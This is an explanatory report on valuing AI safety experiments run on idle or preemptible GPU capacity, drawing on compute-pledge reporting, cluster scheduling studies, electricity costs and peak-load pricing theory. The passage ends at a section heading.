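# How to value AI safety experiments run on spare, preemptible or idle computing capacity

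## Why the price of spare computing time matters for reported safety spending

Companies that develop large AI models train and run them on clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) wired together in data centers. A cluster is never fully busy, and software can run smaller jobs in the gaps and stop them when more important work needs the machines. Some of those jobs can be safety experiments, meaning research on how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to notice when they don't. An accountant could defend putting the cost of such an experiment close to zero, because the company has already paid for the machines, or at a couple of dollars per GPU-hour. The choice affects the company's safety share, the part of its computing cost or computing time that it reports as safety work.

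### The 20% pledge

The best-known promise to devote a share of computing capacity ("compute") to safety came from OpenAI in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, with four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period. It called the team its chief research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

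Less than a year later OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, 2024), based on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, although the team's total never came close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which was GPU capacity beyond the budget, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives the team's actual share as 1–2% of compute. This figure is second-hand, but it fits Kahn's account.

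One of Kahn's sources also complained that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk of the commitment in the fourth. Suppose the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could deliver *H* GPU-hours a year. The first reading gives safety research 4 × 0.20*H* = 0.8*H* GPU-hours over the four years. The second gives 4 × 0.05*H* = 0.2*H*, a quarter as much. The third also gives about 0.2*H*, but most of it would arrive in the fourth year.

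A pledged percentage can also mislead because the total it is based on can grow. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by a date in 2023, and its capacity kept growing afterwards. If its total compute had doubled every year, that fixed amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if none, what the actual percentage was. Their letter is on the website of the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always been to safety efforts across the company, not to a single team.

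The 2023 wording partly supports Kwon. OpenAI had assigned the compute to a problem and expected many teams to work on it. But that problem was the alignment of superintelligence, and OpenAI had described its work on the safety of current models as additional. Under Kwon's broader reading, much ordinary product safety work could count towards the 20%. Since the four-year period runs until July 2027, an outsider could hardly have shown in 2024 that the company had broken its commitment.

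That dispute was about which work counts and when, and it left open which hours count. The pledge does not specify whether hours on spare machines, which the team could use only until someone else needed them, count towards the 20% at the same rate as hours on machines set aside for the team. Some of the flex capacity could have been spare in this sense, but Kahn does not describe where it came from.

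### Newer figures, in three different units

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came closer to a measurement with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers three topics, including how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that it appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley also quotes one of the company's reasons for tracking compute, that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

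EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work accounted for an estimated 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it excluded both work that advances capability and safety together and the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to overall effort.

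Those caveats concern which work counts as safety and how much compute it needs. Neither EconoTimes nor 凤凰网 mentions how Anthropic treated idle machines or interruptible jobs. Their treatment could matter quite a lot over a single week, since a lull between large training runs leaves more room for small experiments.

OpenAI's newer figure resembles its 2023 pledge but measures something different. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported on the computing used by the company's new monitoring in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. An overhead is a ratio to the work it is added to. Adding 20 hours of monitoring to 100 hours of other work makes 120 hours, so monitoring would take a sixth of the total even if it covered everything the company ran. The monitoring is also a running safeguard, whereas the pledge was for research.

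The amount of computing that a dollar pledge provides depends on the price used to value it. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised AI safety researchers in the UK computing worth $250 million over five years, about $50 million a year on average. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* notes that the support is capacity, not grant money, and that UK cloud companies are to provide it. Using two invented prices for an hour on one GPU, $50 million buys 20 million hours at $2.50 and 50 million at $1. Suppliers charge less for time that they may take back at short notice, so a donor who valued such time at the full rate could meet a dollar pledge with many fewer hours than the researchers expected.

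Companies could avoid having to price computing time by reporting only hours. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log all its computing in GPU-hours, convert different chips to a common unit and sort the work into categories. Companies would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Work that helps both safety and capability would count as capability. Idle compute would be a separate category covering spare machines on standby, downtime and new racks not yet in use. In their example disclosure, capabilities research and development takes 64% of the total, other research and development 4%, and idle compute 7%.

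Hours are a cleaner unit, but spare time still complicates them. Suppose that three of those seven idle percentage points were usable, and that the company filled them with safety experiments. Its non-capabilities research would rise from 4% to 7% of all compute, but no customer or capability project would have given up anything, and the company's bill would barely change. The 7% would correctly measure the safety research done but greatly overstate what the company gave up for safety. Dean and Larsen also want such reports to move eventually into channels with real liability, such as financial disclosures, which are in dollars.

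*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of what a company gives up when it spends more compute on safety. In the model, an AI developer divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety compute must come from capability research or from customers, and Gan works out which source leads to a smaller loss of services for customers. Proposals for a minimum safety share, such as the one Gan cites from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise the same question of where the compute should come from. Idle machines would be a third source that seems to take nothing from anybody, so a company that had to meet a minimum share would have a strong reason to use them first.

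Computing can also be measured by the number of calculations the chips perform, rather than in dollars or hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but cautions that this measures spending and not calculations, since some kinds of work use the chips more efficiently than others. The same caution applies to experiments run on spare capacity, because a job that loses an hour's progress with each interruption gets less done per GPU-hour than one that runs undisturbed.

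### The vocabulary

A *GPU-hour* is one GPU available or used for one hour. A *reserved* job has guaranteed access to its GPUs, which lower-priority work cannot take away. A *gap-filling* job runs only on GPUs that reserved jobs are not using. Gap-filling jobs are *preemptible*, meaning the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) may stop them when higher-priority work needs the GPUs.

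*Marginal cost* is the extra spending that one more job causes on a cluster the company has already paid for. *Average cost* is the cluster's cost divided by its GPU-hours, and it depends on whether those are all the hours on the clock, the hours the machines can deliver, or only the hours that jobs used. The *shadow price* of a limited resource is the value that one more unit would add in its best available use. If one more GPU-hour would let a company earn another $3 from customers, and no other use would add more, the shadow price of a GPU-hour is $3, whatever the company paid for the machine.

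These ideas are harder to apply to a gap-filling job than to a reserved one. For a reserved job, the company bought or rented machines for that kind of work and turned other work away to keep them free. Nobody bought a machine for the gap-filling job, which may have displaced no other work and had no guarantee of finishing.

### An example cluster

A worked example makes the choice easier to see. The figures are invented and illustrative, and they describe no real company's cluster.

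A developer runs 10,000 GPUs for a 30-day month, or 720 hours each, which in theory gives 7.2 million GPU-hours. Maintenance, breakdowns and other unavoidable losses take up 1.2 million, leaving a *practical capacity* of 6.0 million. The cluster costs $12 million a month whether or not anything runs on it. Each GPU-hour a job uses adds $0.10, which one can think of as mostly electricity.

| Item | Amount for the month |
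|---|---|
| Theoretical capacity | 7.2 million GPU-hours |
| Practical capacity | 6.0 million GPU-hours |
| Reserved jobs, safety work | 0.15 million GPU-hours |
| Reserved jobs, all other work | 4.35 million GPU-hours |
| Gap-filling jobs, all safety work | 0.6 million GPU-hours |
| Unused practical capacity | 0.9 million GPU-hours |
| Fixed cost | $12 million |
| Running cost | $0.10 per GPU-hour used |
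| Total spending | $12.51 million |

The jobs used 5.1 million GPU-hours, so the running cost is $0.51 million and the fixed cost is the rest of the total.

Safety work used 0.75 million GPU-hours, and four-fifths of that time was in gaps. Write *p*<sub>R</sub> for the price that the developer puts on a reserved GPU-hour and *p*<sub>G</sub> for the price of a gap-filling one. Its reported safety spending is then

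0.15 million × *p*<sub>R</sub> + 0.6 million × *p*<sub>G</sub>.

Raising *p*<sub>G</sub> by one dollar adds $0.6 million to that sum, compared with only $0.15 million for *p*<sub>R</sub>. The figure therefore depends most on *p*<sub>G</sub>, the price with the least evidence behind it. The choice of price can change the reported safety share by a factor of three or more, even when the experiments and machines are the same.

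### Four candidate prices

No AI developer appears to publish the price it puts on spare computing hours. The candidate prices come from accounting, economics and the computing industry, and applying them to safety work rests on reasoning rather than on any company's stated policy.

The lowest candidate for *p*<sub>G</sub> is usually marginal cost, which covers only the cost of running the gap-filling jobs. The developer had already spent the $12 million before the first of these jobs started, so skipping that job would have saved only its electricity.

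Under average cost, the safety team is one of several users of the cluster. Its experiments could not have run without the machines, the building and the staff, so each GPU-hour should include a share of the total cost, regardless of who used it or when. The developer then has to decide which hours to divide the total by, and practical capacity is the best-supported choice.

An economist might ignore the bill and value the GPU-hours at what they would be worth in their best other use, perhaps running a queued capability experiment or serving more customers. This value is the shadow price, and unlike the first two candidates, it does not appear in the developer's accounts. It can be zero at three in the morning and far above average cost in the week before a product launch.

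The last candidate is the *interruptible price*, which buyers pay cloud suppliers for GPU time that the supplier may take back at short notice. A gap-filling job on the company's own cluster gets much the same service, so the developer could value the 0.6 million GPU-hours at the interruptible price for that month.

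## Where spare GPU time comes from and how jobs are fitted into it

In the example cluster, reserved jobs left 1.5 million GPU-hours of practical capacity free over the month, and safety experiments used 0.6 million of them. Real clusters have spare capacity because customer demand falls at night, managers keep machines free for emergencies, teams reserve more than they use, and some free GPUs are located where a large job cannot use them. The cause matters for the price of the spare capacity because it affects how long the GPUs stay free, which jobs can use them, and who has to wait if a job is slow to stop.

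### Daily troughs in demand

User demand varies with the time of day. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) reports that requests at Runway, a company that develops video-generation models, peak around 9 a.m. Eastern time and bottom out around 8 p.m. The trough can be less than half the peak. If Runway kept enough GPUs running for the morning, most of them would be idle at night.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed a similar cycle in 2025. It ran its V3 and R1 models for users on all its nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) during the day and moved some of those nodes to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures for 24 hours in late February 2025, when the service occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. If DeepSeek had kept all 278 nodes for users around the clock, about 51 of them would have been surplus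 on average, which is 18% of the peak number, or roughly 9,800 GPU-hours in one day. The share of this time that research jobs used is unknown.

Models with few users leave more irregular gaps. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, used a week of requests to such models on 1,100 GPUs at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to simulate lending the GPUs out. The simulated system lent out a model's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request and took them back when the next request arrived. The median gap lasted only 62 seconds, but 59% of the idle GPU time fell in gaps of more than an hour. A borrower would therefore get most of its time in long stretches but still be interrupted often, since owners reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day.

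The share of GPU time that Ant Group could lend depended mainly on how quickly the owner's model could resume running. In a simulation, 38% was available if the model resumed in 5 seconds, but less than 8% if it took four minutes, about as long as a restart from disk. The 38% is an upper limit, because the simulation assumes that there is always a borrower and ignores the difficulty of freeing several linked GPUs at once.

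### Headroom and the length of the queue

Headroom is capacity that a company deliberately leaves free to absorb bursts of demand or equipment failures. Dorsey and Kafonek use queueing theory to explain why Runway needs it. Suppose that λ requests arrive per second, that one GPU can finish μ requests per second, and that the service has *c* GPUs. Its utilization is

ρ = λ / (*c*μ).

Assume also that arrivals and processing times both vary at random in the standard way. When every GPU is busy, the chance that at least one request is waiting is ρ, the chance that at least two are waiting is ρ², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the average length of the queue at such times:

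ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = ρ / (1 − ρ).

By Little's law, the average number of requests in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, so dividing that number by the arrival rate gives the average time. This time grows as 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilization, so it doubles whenever the headroom, 1 − ρ, halves. With a single GPU, a request takes on average 10 times its processing time at 90% utilization, 20 times at 95% and 50 times at 98%.

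Larger pools can run with a smaller share of their GPUs idle, because *c* GPUs clear a queue *c* times as fast as one. A common rule of thumb is to take the number of GPUs the average load would keep fully busy and add a small safety factor times the square root of that number. With a factor of 1, a load of 4 GPUs requires 6, leaving a third idle on average, while a load of 400 requires 420, leaving less than 5% idle. A large AI developer should therefore have proportionally less headroom than a small one, unless it splits its fleet into many small pools, such as one for each model.

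Dorsey and Kafonek also show how long the effects of a burst can last. If 100 GPUs each finish one request per second and 95 requests normally arrive per second, a two-minute jump to 110 arrivals per second creates a backlog of 1,200 requests. When arrivals return to normal, the service has only 5 requests per second of headroom, so it needs another four minutes to catch up. A gap-filling job using that headroom would have to leave within seconds to avoid making the backlog worse, so it is doubtful whether headroom counts as spare capacity.

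### Reserved, stranded and barely working GPUs

The best evidence on the other causes comes from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed six months of records from a cluster that 81 Alibaba departments share. The records cover about 14 million jobs and 155,410 GPUs from several manufacturers. Many GPUs were idle even though demand for them was high.

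One reason was caution. Users told the researchers that they reserve more GPUs than they normally need so they can cover daily peaks, special events and the failure of other machines. Part of each reservation is therefore spare capacity that a department, rather than the cluster's operator, chose to keep.

Other GPUs were free but on servers that could not fit the job. If a job takes two GPUs on an eight-GPU server, the remaining six are no use to a job that needs a whole server. A server can also have free GPUs but too few free CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare data for them. Larger jobs can use fewer of the idle GPUs. Li and colleagues found that 5% of idle GPUs were unusable for a request of one GPU and eight CPUs, compared with 28% for eight GPUs and 128 CPUs.

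The network's layout leaves still more GPUs idle. Each of Alibaba's access switches connects roughly 256 to 512 GPUs, and a job that stays on one switch can exchange data faster than one that spans several. The difference in bandwidth was 27% in a benchmark, so users with large models often insist on a single switch. Li and colleagues found that the cluster's A100s, a high-end Nvidia chip, could accept eight 128-GPU jobs if the jobs could span switches, but none if each had to stay on one.

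Small experiments can use many of these scattered GPUs without competing with large jobs, which cannot run on them. Stranded GPUs therefore fit the label "spare" better than headroom does, although an operator can recover some of them by rearranging jobs. Alibaba's software for rearranging jobs reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2% when researchers replayed two months of records.

GPUs can also be idle while a job holds them. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li monitored 319 GPUs at Princeton University for ten days in the fall of 2024 for *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). Half of the jobs used less than 5% of their GPU's computing units on average. Meanwhile, the median job that needed one GPU waited nearly two hours to start, and the median job that needed several waited two days.

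*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured idleness during jobs, second by second, on 756 academic GPUs. In jobs of at least two hours, GPUs with a program loaded did almost nothing for 19.7% of the time, often because they were waiting for data.

Some jobs hold GPUs but never start working. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that 52.70% of the executions the scheduler placed on a machine in Alibaba's released records never became ready to run. This is a share of executions, not of GPU time, so it does not mean that half of Alibaba's capacity was wasted.

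Gap-filling jobs can rarely use the idle time inside another job's allocation, because the two jobs would have to share a GPU, where they can slow each other down or run out of memory. Alibaba's services for generative models typically filled 94% of a GPU's memory while using 5% of its computing units. Spare time for safety experiments therefore comes mostly from whole GPUs that nobody is using for a while.

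### Runway's shared queue

Runway has described in unusual detail how it lends out such GPUs (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026, *No Idle GPUs*). Its system relies on Kueue, an open-source program that decides which jobs may start. Each important team or project has a reserved queue with a quota of GPUs. Everyone else submits jobs to a shared queue, which has a small quota and can borrow whatever the reserved queues are not using.

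Kafonek and Dorsey give an example with three teams:

| Team | Reserved GPUs | In use | Available to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| B | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 152 | 88 | 64 |

The shared queue can fill all 64 free GPUs with work that tolerates interruption, such as batch evaluations. Suppose that team C then submits a training job that needs its 32 GPUs:

1. Kueue detects that team C's queue is short of quota because the shared queue has borrowed it.
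2. It chooses which shared jobs to stop, starting with those of the lowest priority. Between jobs of equal priority, it stops the one that has run for the shortest time.
3. It suspends those jobs and shuts down their processes.
4. Once enough quota is free, it admits team C's job, and a separate scheduler assigns the job to machines.
5. The suspended jobs wait until GPUs are free again. A job that has saved its progress at a checkpoint can restart from there.

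Other schedulers use different rules to choose which jobs to stop. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model developer's own scheduler, which stops the jobs whose interruption displaces the least work in total. Alibaba's scheduler is also designed to limit lost work.

At Runway, a reserved job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start after an eviction begins, because programs need time to shut down and one eviction can set off others. If team C's 32 GPUs did nothing useful during that delay, the team would lose 11 to 16 GPU-hours. The shared jobs cause this loss, but it would not show up in their own electricity use. The delay also rules out lending GPUs that a service may need within two minutes.

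Kafonek and Dorsey report that the system still raised GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points. It also records which reserved queue owns each borrowed GPU, and these records would help with pricing. A company with such software could report reserved and gap-filling safety hours separately without measuring anything new.

### Moving production GPUs to research overnight

Kueue lends GPUs within one cluster, but Runway serves its customers from other clusters, partly so that a faulty research job cannot take down the product. To use the evening trough, the company has to move whole servers between clusters. Dorsey and Kafonek estimate that each move takes 20 to 60 minutes, because the software has to empty the server, remove it from one cluster and set it up in the other. A server that goes to research for the night and returns in the morning would spend between 40 minutes and two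 hours being moved between clusters.

Because moves are slow, Runway plans them in advance. It divides the week into five time windows, including a weekday peak from 8:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. For each window, a program uses the past seven days of requests and adds GPUs one step at a time to whichever model's queue is most urgent. It simulates the queues and stops once 98% of requests to each model would meet their waiting-time target. Research can use the GPUs that production does not need in that window.

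Runway labels the servers that research borrows from production as temporary. Jobs from the shared queue go to these servers first, while teams' reserved quotas stay on servers that never move. When production needs its capacity back before the morning peak, the system evicts the shared jobs and puts them back in the queue. Dorsey and Kafonek write that "there is no tradeoff", because Runway now runs fewer production GPUs and its users wait less. That may be true for customers and teams with reserved quotas, but shared jobs still lose any progress since their last checkpoint.

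### What low-priority jobs added at Alibaba

Alibaba does something similar on a much larger scale and reclaims GPUs much faster. A department that temporarily does not need some of its reserved GPUs can put its task on standby in return for a rebate. The system stops the task's main process but keeps its software environment in place, so the task can resume quickly. A low-priority job then uses the GPUs at a discounted rate.

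When the owner returns, the system warns the low-priority job and gives it up to 60 seconds to save its work. Evictions took 13 seconds on average, and the system had to forcibly kill fewer than 5% of the jobs. Runway's 20 to 30 minutes includes starting the reserved job, so the figures are not quite comparable. Even so, the gap between the two companies suggests that the amount of usable idle time depends as much on the software as on the pattern of demand.

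Standby capacity rose sharply late at night, reaching up to 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. If that figure covers a single hour, it equals about 10,000 GPUs, or 6% of the fleet. On average, low-priority jobs used 90% of the standby hours.

Across the whole cluster, high-priority jobs occupied 68% of GPU capacity, and low-priority jobs raised this to 93%. The extra 25 percentage points count GPUs that a job held, whether or not the job kept them busy. Without the cheaper low-priority option, some users might have paid for high priority, so not all of that capacity would necessarily have been idle.

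Offline inference, in which a model processes a batch of inputs with no user waiting, ran at low priority 98.6% of the time. This category includes both model evaluation and the generation of training data, which the records do not separate. Training ran at high priority 94.1% of the time, and interactive development and services for users did so 99.6% of the time.

The study leaves out the pre-training of the largest models, which typically has its own clusters with the newest hardware. Alibaba's 25 points are therefore a poor guide to how much time is free on the machines where a leading developer trains its next model. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) gives some indication from a much smaller cluster, with records of jobs from a Japanese project that adapted language models for medicine on 800 GPUs. The median job on 17 to 32 nodes kept its GPUs busy 98.4% of the time,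 and most jobs of that size were training. Gaps in a cluster like that would appear mainly between training runs.

### Which safety experiments fit

The developers that run these systems have not said which safety experiments they run on spare GPU time, but the traits of suitable work are well known. According to Phung and Thain (2025), the work should divide into many small, independent tasks, the failure of one task should not stop the rest, and it should not matter much when a particular task finishes.

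Batch safety evaluations are well suited to spare GPU time. To measure how often a model helps with dangerous requests, a researcher might send it 10,000 prompts and score the answers. Each prompt is independent, so an eviction affects only the few in progress. Short, separate training runs are also suitable, such as training a small classifier on a model's saved internal activity or repeating a brief fine-tuning run with different random seeds.

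Phung and Thain tested how such work performs on leftover GPUs at the University of Notre Dame. They had a small language model check about 150,000 factual claims, which took 11.4 hours on one dedicated GPU and 13.1 minutes with access to as many as 186 leftover GPUs. With a careless set-up, it took 1.6 days, more than three times as long as on the dedicated GPU.

The main difference was how often tasks had to reload the software and the model. When each task contained a single claim, keeping both loaded between tasks cut the average time per task from 15.1 seconds to 0.32 seconds.

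The fast result also shows why GPU-hours on leftover machines are hard to compare with GPU-hours on reserved ones. If all 186 GPUs had worked for the full 13.1 minutes, the job would have used about 41 GPU-hours, against 11.4 on the dedicated machine. Many of the leftover GPUs were older, slower models. A company that counted only hours could report up to three and a half times as much research for the same result.

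Interruptions can distort an evaluation's results as well as slow it down. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a scheduler that may stop any running task at any time. It warns against regenerating interrupted answers from scratch. Long answers are more likely to be interrupted, so restarting them leaves too many short answers in the finished set.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and 60% of long answers but 95% of short ones finish without an interruption. If the system generates a new answer from scratch after each interruption, only 39% of the final answers will be long. A safety evaluation could then underestimate any behavior that appears mainly in long answers. DeepSeek avoids this problem by saving each piece of text as the model produces it, so an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped.

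Evaluations of AI agents need more protection from eviction because an agent may work with software tools for hours. At DeepSeek, the program that directs an agent used to run on the same preemptible GPUs as the training job, so an eviction destroyed that program even when the agent's working files survived. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains that the company moved the program to machines outside the preemptible pool. An eviction now stops only the model's own computation, and the agent can carry on when the GPUs return.

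Pausing a job also wastes less work than restarting it. In a test by Shi and colleagues on one server, borrowing jobs produced 22% more text per unit of GPU time when the system paused and resumed their requests than when it abandoned and requeued them.

Long training runs on many linked GPUs fit badly into spare GPU time, because all the GPUs have to be free at once, ideally close together on the network, and losing one can stop the whole run. Suppose that each node has a 1% chance per hour of its owner wanting it back, independently of the others. An experiment on one node then has a 79% chance of running uninterrupted for a day, while a run on 32 nodes has about a 0.04% chance. The larger run would have to restart from checkpoints repeatedly, each time after waiting for 32 suitable nodes. In the Japanese project, 13.6% of the jobs on 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week.

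In the same project, single-node jobs made up 76.9% of all jobs but only 1.8% of GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of jobs and 73.3% of GPU time. A safety team could therefore run many small experiments in a few percent of a cluster's GPU time, but it would need a reservation to train a large model in a safer way.

Engineers are starting to loosen this limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a method that divides a training run among groups of chips, so the run continues when some drop out and later rejoin. Some of its experiments used "scavenged" chips that were available for only part of the run, but the model in those experiments had 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

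Another approach is to split the job. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and then learns from their scores. *Spotlight* (2026) describes a system that trains image-generation models this way. The system produces the outputs on interruptible GPUs and saves unfinished ones on reserved machines.

Some safety work is small enough to fit into the gaps but cannot wait for them. A researcher interactively exploring a model's internal workings needs the GPU to stay available, which is presumably why Alibaba's developers almost always paid for high priority. Tests required before a model's release have a deadline, and monitors that check live conversations have to respond immediately. Safety researchers given only gap-filling time could run plenty of evaluations but would struggle to do much of this other work, however many GPU-hours their company reported.

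## The case for marginal cost

Managers often treat capacity that they already own as free. Damodaran, in *Side Costs and Benefits*, a set of finance lectures, gives the example of a new iron ore mine at Vale, a Brazilian mining company. The mine would use Vale's existing distribution system, and its manager argues that this costs nothing because the system "has been paid for already". An AI developer that runs safety experiments in the gaps of its cluster could make much the same argument:

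1. The company has already paid for the cluster, or has committed itself to paying, and gets no money back when a GPU sits idle.
2. A gap-filling job uses only GPU-hours that no other job wanted.
3. The job gives up its GPUs at once when a reserved job needs them.
4. The company therefore gives up only the running cost.

In the example cluster, the gap-filling jobs used 0.6 million GPU-hours at $0.10 each, which comes to $60,000, or less than half a percent of the month's spending.

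A higher price can do harm if researchers have to pay it. Suppose a safety team values an experiment at $0.50 per GPU-hour. The team would run it at the marginal cost of $0.10 but not at $2. At $2 the GPU stays idle, and the company loses 40 cents of net value per GPU-hour without saving any of its fixed costs.

### What the running cost contains

Most of the running cost is electricity, and what matters here is how much more a GPU uses when busy than when idle. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used measurements of a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle and an average of 7.79 kilowatts while training a language model. The difference is 0.75 kilowatts per GPU. At 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US rate that Lei and colleagues used, a busy hour adds about 10 cents per GPU, so the invented figure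 for the example cluster is realistic.

The marginal cost excludes the 1.8 kilowatts the server draws when idle, because the company pays for that power anyway. If the operator would otherwise have switched the server off, the marginal cost includes the full 7.79 kilowatts and rises to about 13 cents.

The safety job's marginal cost also depends slightly on whether the idle GPU would have had a program loaded. Vadari (2026) found in *The Model Parking Tax* that an H100 drew 71.8 watts with no program loaded and 121.7 watts with a program loaded but doing nothing. A GPU that would have spent the night holding a model ready for customers already draws those extra 50 watts, so the job costs about 0.7 cents an hour less to run there. The gap was larger in 18 days of records that Vadari collected from 14 H100s in regular service, which averaged 74.7 watts without a program and 145.5 watts with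 one. On those figures, the job would cost about 1 cent an hour less.

Jobs that leave GPUs idle part of the time use less electricity. In one run that Newkirk and colleagues examined, training an image classifier kept the GPUs only 36% busy, and the server drew 4.6 kilowatts. The extra electricity for such a job would cost about 5 cents per GPU-hour.

These figures include the fans inside the server but exclude the data center's cooling, which grows roughly in proportion to the servers' electricity use. If cooling and power losses add a fifth, the cost rises from 10 cents to 12. A company that buys electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would pay about 7 cents in total.

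Storage, network traffic and staff time are harder to measure. Checkpoints and saved outputs take up disk space, and moving data between sites can cost extra, although traffic inside the cluster uses cables and switches that the company already owns. Staff time counts only if the jobs cause extra work. An engineer who costs $25,000 a month and spends a tenth of that time on gap-filling jobs adds $2,500, or 0.4 cents per GPU-hour in the example. The safety researchers' salaries are a research cost and are not part of the price of computing time.

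### Peak-load pricing

Economists developed the theory behind this argument to price electricity. Power companies cannot store electricity cheaply, just as nobody can save an idle GPU-hour, and demand for both varies by the hour. Joskow and Léautier, in *Optimal Wholesale Pricing and Investment in Generation*, credit the French economist Marcel Boiteux with the formal solution in 1949. The price should equal the running cost when demand is below capacity, and rise to what the last customer is willing to pay when demand reaches capacity.

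The power company then recovers the cost of its plants entirely from peak hours. In Joskow and Léautier's example, a megawatt of capacity costs €60,000 a year and the fuel for a megawatt-hour costs €50. If the plants are full for only 200 hours a year, the price in those hours must average €300 above the fuel cost. Similarly, in winter a beach hotel room on Cape Cod costs little more than the cleaning, and in summer it costs much more.

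A two-period example shows why off-peak users pay nothing for capacity. The numbers come from the *Mock Midterm Examination* (2003) for an MIT course on regulation, with GPUs in place of power plants. At a price of *p* dollars, users want 100 − *p* thousand GPUs during the day and 50 − *p* thousand at night. Running a GPU costs $2 per period, and owning it costs $4 per day however much it runs.

The company should keep adding GPUs until the last daytime user is willing to pay just enough to cover the cost of owning and running one, which is $6. At that price, daytime users want 94,000 GPUs. At night the price falls to $2 and users want 48,000, so 46,000 GPUs are idle. Daytime users contribute 94,000 × $4 = $376,000 a day towards owning the GPUs, which exactly covers that cost. If the company charged $4 at night to share the cost of ownership, nighttime use would fall to 46,000. Another 2,000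 GPUs would be idle even though people valued them at more than the cost of running them.

*Peak Loads and Efficient Pricing* (Steiner, 1957) solves a two-period problem of this kind. *Peak-load pricing and optimal capacity under indivisibility constraints* (Williamson, 1966) covers capacity that a company can add only in large lumps.

A developer that relies on this theory has to apply it to both kinds of job. If it charges none of the example cluster's $12 million fixed cost to gap-filling jobs, it has to charge all of it to the 4.5 million reserved GPU-hours, at about $2.67 each. Reserved safety work would then cost more per hour than if the fixed cost were spread across every job. The developer could not use the theory to defend counting gap-filling hours at ten cents while leaving their share of the fixed cost out of the price of reserved hours.

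Charging off-peak users only the marginal cost recovers a much smaller share of the total cost for GPUs than for power stations. In Joskow and Léautier's example, capacity costs only €6.85 when spread over every hour of the year, so off-peak customers who pay €50 for fuel still cover 88% of the average cost. The example cluster's fixed cost is $1.67 per theoretical GPU-hour, so a user who pays the marginal cost of ten cents covers less than 6% of the total. A mistake about whether a GPU-hour was off-peak therefore matters much more than the same mistake about a power station.

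### Discounts at shared computing centers

Some operators already price interruptible work roughly this way. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) describes the internal charges on Google's shared clusters. The lowest-priority jobs are free, "best-effort batch" jobs are charged a low price, and production jobs pay full price. The scheduler evicts cheaper jobs to make room for production. In 2019 best-effort batch jobs used about 20% of capacity across eight clusters, considerably more than in 2011, partly because much of the free work had moved into that tier.

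Research centers give scientists a fixed allocation of computing time and deduct the charge for each job from it. NERSC, a US supercomputing center, lets projects run interruptible, very low-priority "overrun" jobs at no charge, but only after they have used up their allocation, according to its *QOSes and Charges*. NCAR, the US atmospheric research center, charges interruptible jobs at 20% of the regular rate.

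These charges help operators ration machines and are not estimates of electricity costs, but they support a large discount for interruptible time. At Google and NERSC, only jobs near the back of the queue are free.

### When experiments fill the trough

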